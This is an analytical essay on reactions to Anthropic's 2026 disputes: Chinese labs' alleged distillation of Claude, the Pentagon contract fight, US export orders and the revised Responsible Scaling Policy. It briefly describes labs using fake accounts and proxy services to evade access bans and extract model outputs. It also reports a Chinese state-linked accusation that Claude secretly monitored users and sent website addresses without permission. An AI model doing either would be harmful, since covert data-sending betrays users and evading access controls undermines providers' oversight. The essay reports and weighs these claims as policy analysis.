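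That version of the argument is sound, but it applies to fewer people than Guanxin implied. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out in April, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, it takes 800 gigabytes just to store them, which is all the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips. A bank or a university can afford that. Most other users would rent the model from a cloud company, which could then keep records of them much as Anthropic does. They could at least choose among several hosts, or run a smaller and weaker model at home.

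The labs in Anthropic's post were also unusual customers, because they were using proxy services to get around a ban and Anthropic had to examine its records closely to identify them. An ordinary customer has less reason to fear being identified. But Anthropic can't look for disguised labs without examining other people's traffic too, so Guanxin's privacy concern was reasonable.

In June the US government gave Guanxin a better example than Anthropic had given. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required Anthropic to cut off everyone who wasn't an American national, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) saw an opening for cheaper Chinese models. Businesses that had built their software on Fable lost access to it through no fault of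 their own. If they had rented an open-weight model from a host that cut them off, they could have run the same model on another host.

### Scholars in the first weeks

At first, Chinese scholars wrote more about the Pentagon dispute than about distillation. Gao Lingyun, a researcher quoted by the Atlantic Council, argued that the US government was using national security as "a political tool" to make companies serve its interests. Gao thought the term "national security" loses its moral authority when a government can define it however it likes.

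Other commentators in the Atlantic Council's survey thought Anthropic had partly brought this on itself. American AI companies had told Washington that their technology was vital to national security, because this helped them win contracts and favorable rules. The more Washington believed them, the more reason it had to take control. This argument fits the June export order well, as officials restricted Anthropic's models because they thought them too valuable to let China have. It is less convincing about the Pentagon, which wanted control of Claude mainly because it was already using the model in classified work.

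US officials often warn that Chinese law can force companies to help the country's intelligence services. These Chinese analysts made a similar argument about the United States, asking why anyone abroad should trust American AI if Hegseth could threaten to compel Anthropic to hand over an unrestricted Claude. The Atlantic Council considered this a real contradiction in American policy, and it was probably the most uncomfortable Chinese criticism for Washington. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and win one of its two cases.

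Weijin Research, an independent research firm, had described Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a "powerful commercial moat", a lasting advantage over competitors, especially with companies and governments. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic for that same emphasis, Weijin asked whether any technology company was safe in such a political climate. It saw the punishment as a warning to entrepreneurs and to skilled people deciding where to work.

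On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University published *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026), which presented the dispute as a contest over who gets to define AI safety. It summarized the ultimatum, the two threats and the ban in fairly neutral terms, and said that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they feared that commercial pressure would crowd out safety.

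### Taiwan

Taiwanese writers were in a different position, because Taiwan might one day need the American military's help against China. Pei-Shiue Hsieh of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that ethical limits only bind democracies. He compared Anthropic's refusal with the treaty that kept the United States from building intermediate-range missiles while China, which had never joined, built up an advantage in them. A user of the Taiwanese forum PTT asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the Chinese army what it could use his model for, and a Threads user thought Anthropic was foolish to bargain with the US government when it depended on it so much. Others worried more about the precedent. futureaitw (2026), in *Anthropic 被列供應鏈國安風險* ("Anthropic listed as a supply chain security risk"), asked who would dare say no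 to the military once a government could label a technology company a national security threat. futureaitw added that many Taiwanese startups hope to win American government contracts and would have to decide how much their own principles mattered to them.

### Harder views from May onward

CGAIG turned to distillation in May, after the White House memo and the State Department's cable. Its *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accused Washington of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained two well-known models, Alpaca and Vicuna, on data from OpenAI's GPT models, and nobody had called that a threat to national security. The center also thought American companies wanted protection because they were spending billions of dollars to train each model while competitors could acquire similar abilities cheaply.

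Its best-known example was Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere released in March for its tool Cursor. Developers found the name of a Kimi model in its responses, and Anysphere then admitted that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This embarrassed Anysphere, which had promoted the model without mentioning Kimi. The example is weaker as an answer to Anthropic's accusation, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use. Anysphere didn't need fake accounts to get them, and building on them isn't distillation.

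CGAIG was more careful about how much distillation helps. It called the method a real shortcut but argued that it can't provide the deeper innovations behind Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's ways of processing long texts with less computation. Nathan Lambert, whom the center cites, had made a similar argument in February. The center also expected an American crackdown to raise the cost of late-stage training in the short term and leave "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data". This suggests it thought some developers were relying on answers from American models.

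Xiao was less dismissive of the American concerns in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, noting that the belief that China's progress depended on American technology was shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not", and that Americans increasingly saw the competition as a matter of national security.

Anthropic gave its critics more to object to on 14 May, when it published a policy paper on what the AI competition might look like in 2028. In it, Anthropic urged Washington to tighten chip controls, penalize distillation and promote American AI abroad, so that the United States could keep a lead of 12 to 24 months. Trump was due in Beijing that month. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and said that a technology company had no business advising its government on how to contain China.

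Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) suggested a commercial motive for Anthropic's paper. It said Anthropic charged two to three times as much as OpenAI for the same amount of text, and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek, so it had a good reason to want its cheaper competitors out of the way. The newspaper also found that Anthropic was advertising for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and suggested that the company cut its prices instead. The motive is believable, but the article never discusses whether Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts.

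The clearest change came from CGAIG. On 17 June, Yao, who had co-written the center's restrained account in February, published a much more critical paper with four colleagues, CGAIG's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. On 4 June it proposed that leading labs in several countries should be able to slow or pause their work together. The paper suggested that talk of safety helped support Anthropic's valuation.

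The authors now treated the two red lines as part of Anthropic's brand. They argued that the limits mainly protected Americans and left Anthropic free to help with military and intelligence work abroad. They cited a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. This was a more practical worry for Chinese readers than anything in Anthropic's Pentagon contract, since China would be an obvious target.

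The criticism is accurate about surveillance, because Anthropic's red line there covers only Americans. It is much less accurate about Anthropic's other red line, fully autonomous weapons, because if the US military used them, the people most likely to die by mistake would be foreigners.

Anthropic had kept campaigning on China since February. It was also no longer simply the Pentagon's victim, because the NSA was using its newest model. The scholars were also responding to a new American measure. They ended by joking that Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have read Anthropic's call for a pause and decided to apply it to Anthropic first.

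### What Beijing said later

China's government responded in April, when the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation, though it had not immediately replied to Anthropic's blog post in February. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Foreign Ministry called them "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

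The American accusations grew over the summer. According to Seth, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said on 15 July that "virtually all" of China's leading labs were distilling American models and that the company was closing "on the order of millions" of accounts involved in it each week. In February, Anthropic had reported about 24,000 accounts in total. A week after Chhabra's statement, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make Kimi K3, and officials began to talk about sanctions.

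The Commerce Ministry replied by accusing the US of "AI hegemonism", in the words of The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. The ministry's best argument was that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them. This is a fair objection to the idea that K3 owed most of its abilities to Fable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, or earlier distillation from older models.

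CSET pointed out in the introduction to its translation that the ministry's flat denial is hard to reconcile with its claim that distillation is common in both countries. The ministry may have meant that Chinese labs use the technique in ordinary ways and don't steal anything, but it didn't say how it would distinguish ordinary use from theft.

In late August, Chinese media again criticized Anthropic by name. Yuyuantantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The post accused Claude of secretly monitoring users and sending out the addresses of websites without permission. According to Bloomberg, the account often signals official thinking. The account also set conditions for the AI talks that China and the United States were planning before Xi Jinping's visit in September. It said Washington would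 first have to prove that American AI companies followed the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

Chinese officials had a more specific fear about Mythos, according to people familiar with their thinking who spoke to Bloomberg. The officials worried about the United States using such a model as a weapon against China, and they asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China have it for normal purposes. The fear and the wish for access are compatible, because a government that expects an enemy to search its networks with Mythos has a strong reason to want to search them first.

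The Commerce Ministry issued a longer statement on 9 September, the day after three American agencies named six Chinese companies in their advisory. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. The ministry now openly defended distillation as "a common practice through which AI models learn from one another" and a way to help poorer countries benefit from AI. It repeated that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and said the companies had admitted this in their own research reports.

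It still didn't discuss the evidence. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that the government's rejection of the advisory also didn't answer the allegations against each company or dispute the account of how the companies had disguised their requests. The labs themselves could have answered those points, but Alibaba, for one, still hadn't responded publicly to Anthropic's June accusation when Bloomberg wrote about it at the end of August.

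The ministry's new argument in the September statement was that certain American AI companies were abusing their market position by putting broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. It called these restrictions 霸王条款, literally "overlord clauses", an everyday Chinese expression for one-sided terms that a customer can't negotiate. It named no company, but the description fits Anthropic, which had shut out Chinese-controlled businesses a year earlier.

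This came closer to addressing Anthropic's complaint than anything Beijing had said before, because the labs had used proxy services to get around such restrictions. If the restrictions were unfair, evading them might look less like fraud. But a customer who objects to a seller's terms can usually buy from someone else, and the ministry did not defend the use of false identities. The ministry ended by offering to discuss distillation in the planned talks and warning that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese AI companies.

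## Did Anthropic contradict itself by restricting both Chinese labs and the US military?

Anthropic could oppose both the Chinese labs and the Pentagon without contradicting itself, but its reasons were less even-handed than they sounded. Critics reasonably ask whom its limits protect, and why it dropped a safety pledge the day after publicly warning about unsafe Chinese models.

### Can a company that took books complain about copying?

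Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, attacked it within hours of the disclosure. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and had paid multi-billion-dollar settlements for it, according to Free Press Journal's *You've Stolen Data Too*. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Anthropic trained Claude on other people's work without their permission.
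2. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained their models on Claude's answers without Anthropic's permission.
3. Nobody can fairly complain of treatment they have given to others.

Musk exaggerated the amount, since the settlement he had in mind was for $1.5 billion. Semafor reported that he later admitted in court, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. That makes him an awkward person to make this argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

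Its weakness is that "without permission" covers both lawful and unlawful conduct. Judge William Alsup separated the two in June 2025, in a case authors brought against Anthropic. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, he ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Buying and scanning printed books was also fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes his finding that Anthropic kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again.

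The authors' remaining claims were therefore mostly about piracy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the $750 that courts most commonly award. The authors gave up their claims over past downloading and copying, but they can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic has done since August 2025. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

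Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It says it trained no commercially released model on them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Alsup wrote that Anthropic had not used the copies "only" for training, which implies that it trained something on them, presumably models it never released commercially.

Anthropic's best reply to Musk is that it never objected to learning from another model's answers in itself. Its post called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Anthropic complained that the labs had used fake accounts, broken its terms of service and got around its ban on use in China. Alsup's ruling rests on a similar distinction between what a company learns from a text and how it obtained it.

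That reply works against both the labs and Anthropic. If the means of access matter, downloading millions of pirated books is at least as bad as opening accounts under false names. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, so it presumably paid for some of Claude's answers. Anthropic paid the pirated books' authors only after they sued. Other accusations are still unresolved, including a separate case Lichtenberg mentions over scraping Reddit, which may be the closest parallel to the labs' conduct. In August, Sony and Warner sued Anthropic, Amodei and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann, over what they called a "brazen campaign" of torrenting and scraping tens of thousands of songs, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026).

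The distinction leaves another unfairness in place. Under Alsup's ruling, an author who sells a book can't stop the buyer from training a model on it. Anthropic's terms of service forbid its customers from doing the same with Claude's answers. Anthropic is using a contract to claim a power over its own output that it persuaded a court to deny to authors. This is legally coherent because Claude's customers accept a contract and book buyers don't, but few authors could make their readers sign one.

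The claim that nobody can complain about being treated as they have treated others is also too strong. A burglar whose own home is burgled can still report it, and the police should investigate. Anthropic's record makes its indignation harder to sympathize with, but it doesn't affect whether the labs ran 24,000 fake accounts.

The record does affect what Anthropic can reasonably ask for. The authors got money and the destruction of the files, while Anthropic wanted the US government to restrict a whole country's supply of chips. In *AI and the national security calculus*, Reddy (2026) accepts that the labs broke the terms of service and that American companies may block them. He objects to the demand for a coordinated industry and government response, which he thinks would entrench a few dominant firms. A broken contract can't justify such a broad measure, so Anthropic's policy case depends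 on its claims about danger.

### Did the Pentagon's demand defeat the safeguards argument?

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, also rejects Anthropic's warning that models distilled from Claude would lose its safeguards and end up in foreign armies and surveillance systems. He says the American military could use the original models for surveillance, cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic raised concerns, the government threatened to remove it, and OpenAI accepted a more permissive contract. Reddy argues that it makes little sense to fear the copies for lacking guardrails if the originals have no dependable ones when a government uses them.

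Reddy treats two kinds of protection as one. Claude's training and Anthropic's monitoring are meant to stop anyone from getting help with a bioweapon, while the contract limits restrict one known customer. Even if Hegseth had won everything he asked for, the Pentagon would have had a less restricted Claude on closed networks, and the public version would still have refused to explain how to grow a pathogen. By contrast, when a lab publishes the weights of an unprotected model, anyone can download it. Reddy's objection therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's warning about terrorists and criminals.

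Anthropic's warning about governments is harder to defend. In its post, the company feared that authoritarian states would use distilled models for "offensive cyber operations, disinformation campaigns, and mass surveillance". Three days later, Amodei listed cyber operations among the ways Claude was already helping the US military. Rosen's Oxford commentary, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, also points out that neither Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Anthropic evidently objects less to some of these activities when the United States carries them out.

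The argument can be repaired by adding the premise that elected governments answerable to courts and voters deserve more trust with dangerous tools than autocracies do. Many people reasonably believe this. Anthropic could believe it and still refuse Hegseth, because it doesn't require trusting the American government with everything. But the premise offers little to a person in Brazil or Germany, who can't vote in American elections and would be a foreigner to both sides.

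Reddy also suggests that if distillation is so risky, American labs should consider withholding their models from the public. Anthropic kept selling Claude after February, so it must have thought the risk from those models tolerable. But it held back Mythos in April. It seems to accept Reddy's reasoning for its most dangerous models, and to set the threshold for withholding a model higher than the tone of its February post suggested.

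### Did Anthropic arm the state against itself?

The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* argues that Anthropic's own warnings about AI gave the Pentagon a reason to override the company's limits. Anthropic and other leading labs had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for controls on its spread. If AI is that powerful, the paper argues, an elected government has a stronger claim to control it than a company does.

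The article draws on Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He argues that so many people have an incentive to build competing models that a few responsible companies can't keep control of the technology. He thinks open-source development is ultimately safer because the best defense against AI is more AI.

Both premises of the argument are fairly sound. Amodei had made the nuclear comparison, and most people would rather leave a nuclear weapon with a president than with a chief executive. The problem is the word "control". Democracies control dangerous technologies mainly through laws, licenses and inspections, which can bind the government's own agencies too. Nuclear arms control also limits what states may build and test. Someone who took the comparison seriously could want tighter limits on the military than Anthropic's two red lines. The comparison also doesn't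 show that a defense secretary may punish a supplier for turning down a contract term.

Anthropic's language also probably didn't give the Pentagon a useful argument in practice. Hegseth's January strategy applied to every AI supplier, regardless of what it had said about nuclear weapons, and Emil Michael could have made his case against a vendor's veto to a company that saw no special danger in AI. The Takshashila article predicted that Anthropic would settle and accept "all lawful purposes", but the company sued.

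The June export order on Fable came months later, but it fits the article's theory much better because it was plainly a non-proliferation measure. It subjected Anthropic to the kind of rule the company had recommended, which is uncomfortable but not a contradiction. Having recommended such rules, Anthropic can't treat the government's wish to control powerful models as illegitimate in itself. It can only object to the methods, which is mostly what it did in court.

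### The safety pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its public framework for preventing its own models from causing a catastrophe. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk at an acceptable level, which implied that it would pause if those protections fell behind. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. To critics, this showed that Anthropic's limits were negotiable, when it had just called other people's models unsafe and was telling the Pentagon that some limits were a matter of conscience.

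The most careful outside account of the change is *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves several of the harder requirements into the second group. In return, Anthropic promised a public assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals. It did not lower any existing protections. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its standards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protections.

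Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous, some of the later requirements were nearly impossible for one company to meet, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, CNN).

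No public evidence links the change to the Pentagon. A source told CNN that the two were unrelated, and Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal the same, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols*. These denials are weak evidence because one comes from an unnamed source and the other from Anthropic itself.

The drafting history is better evidence. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a long post published the same day by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change "for about a year now" and wished it had come much faster. Anthropic also released its first full risk report and its roadmap with the policy, and it could hardly have written all of that between Monday's summons and Tuesday.

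Changing the scaling policy would have been a poor concession too, because the policy covers when Anthropic may train and release its models, and Hegseth cared about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic also kept both red lines.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that neither the announcement nor the Time interview mentioned the Pentagon. This omission is consistent with the two matters being unrelated, but also with Anthropic wanting people to think they were. The company may have chosen the day of the announcement with the dispute in mind, but it seems to have made the decision much earlier. The government influenced that decision only in the broad sense that Anthropic no longer expected it to pass strong safety rules.

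A less noticed change is harder to reconcile with the accusation against the Chinese labs. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to protect the weights of its future models against theft by state-backed attackers once those models became capable enough. Williams and Freund note that this standard now appears only among the recommendations for the industry. On Tuesday, Anthropic stopped promising to keep a government like China's from stealing its future models, a day after warning that labs under the control of the Chinese Communist Party were extracting Claude's abilities. Stealing the weights would give an attacker the whole model, which is worth far more than 16 million of its answers.

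Karnofsky's defense is that no company could reach that level of security in the next two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He is probably right. But Anthropic was asking Washington to treat the copying of Claude as urgent while deciding that it would have to give up too much to prevent the worst kind of copying itself.

Kaplan's reasoning also raises a problem for the red lines. If it is pointless to stop training when competitors won't, why refuse to help with autonomous weapons when OpenAI or xAI might? One answer is that Anthropic seemed to have less to lose by refusing. It could have lost its place among the leading labs by pausing, while in February the red lines seemed to put only one contract at risk. (The possible losses later grew much larger, and Anthropic still kept the red lines.) Another answer is that the scaling policy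 was meant to reduce danger, which one company's pause might not do, whereas refusing to take part in something you think is wrong makes sense even if someone else then does it.

The strongest charge is that Anthropic let people rely on a promise it could withdraw. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one person wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples, but his post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was a binding commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

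Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first but came to prefer that Anthropic state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it was unlikely to keep. They seem right about the policy, but Anthropic's credibility is still damaged, so its later statements about its limits deserve somewhat less trust. By 8 July the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

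### Does one principle explain both stances?

The Chinese column Xinzhi Observatory offered the most sympathetic explanation in the spring, which is that Anthropic wants limits on dangerous AI no matter who holds it. That principle would make the two stances compatible, but it leaves out a great deal of Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic agreed to most of what the Pentagon wanted, including operational planning and automated missile defense. As the dispute became public in February, the company told Axios that it was still committed to supporting American national security. It also shut out Chinese-owned companies altogether. A company worried mainly about anyone having dangerous capabilities would have hesitated over at least some of these decisions.

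A different principle fits Anthropic's actions better: the United States and its allies should lead in powerful AI and use it for defense, except in ways that would threaten Americans' freedom or that the technology can't yet handle safely. Amodei's statement of 26 February is close to this principle, since he talks of defeating autocratic adversaries and makes two exceptions. The table compares the two principles with what Anthropic did.

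| What Anthropic did | Limits for everyone | An American lead, with limits at home |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed distillation by Chinese labs | Fits | Fits |
| Refused fully autonomous weapons for now | Fits | Fits |
| Refused mass surveillance of Americans only | Fits partly | Fits |
| Helped the US military with operational planning and cyber operations | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Excluded companies because of Chinese ownership | Fits poorly | Fits |
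| Stopped promising to pause if its protections fell behind | Fits poorly | Fits |

The right-hand column fits so well partly because it was easy to write after the events. Self-interest would also predict much of the table, since Anthropic gains when Chinese rivals lose access to Claude and to chips. The Takshashila article describes the nuclear comparison as an attempt at regulatory capture as well as a safety argument. But self-interest doesn't explain well why Anthropic refused the Pentagon. The refusal may have helped its public reputation, but it put far more revenue at risk than one contract was worth.

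The principle that America should lead in AI makes Anthropic's positions consistent but also partisan. A Chinese lab has no reason to accept it, and neither does anyone who doubts that Washington will use its lead well. It is also uncomfortable for America's allies. According to Rosen, Britain's defense ministry gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, yet the red line on mass surveillance does not protect British citizens.
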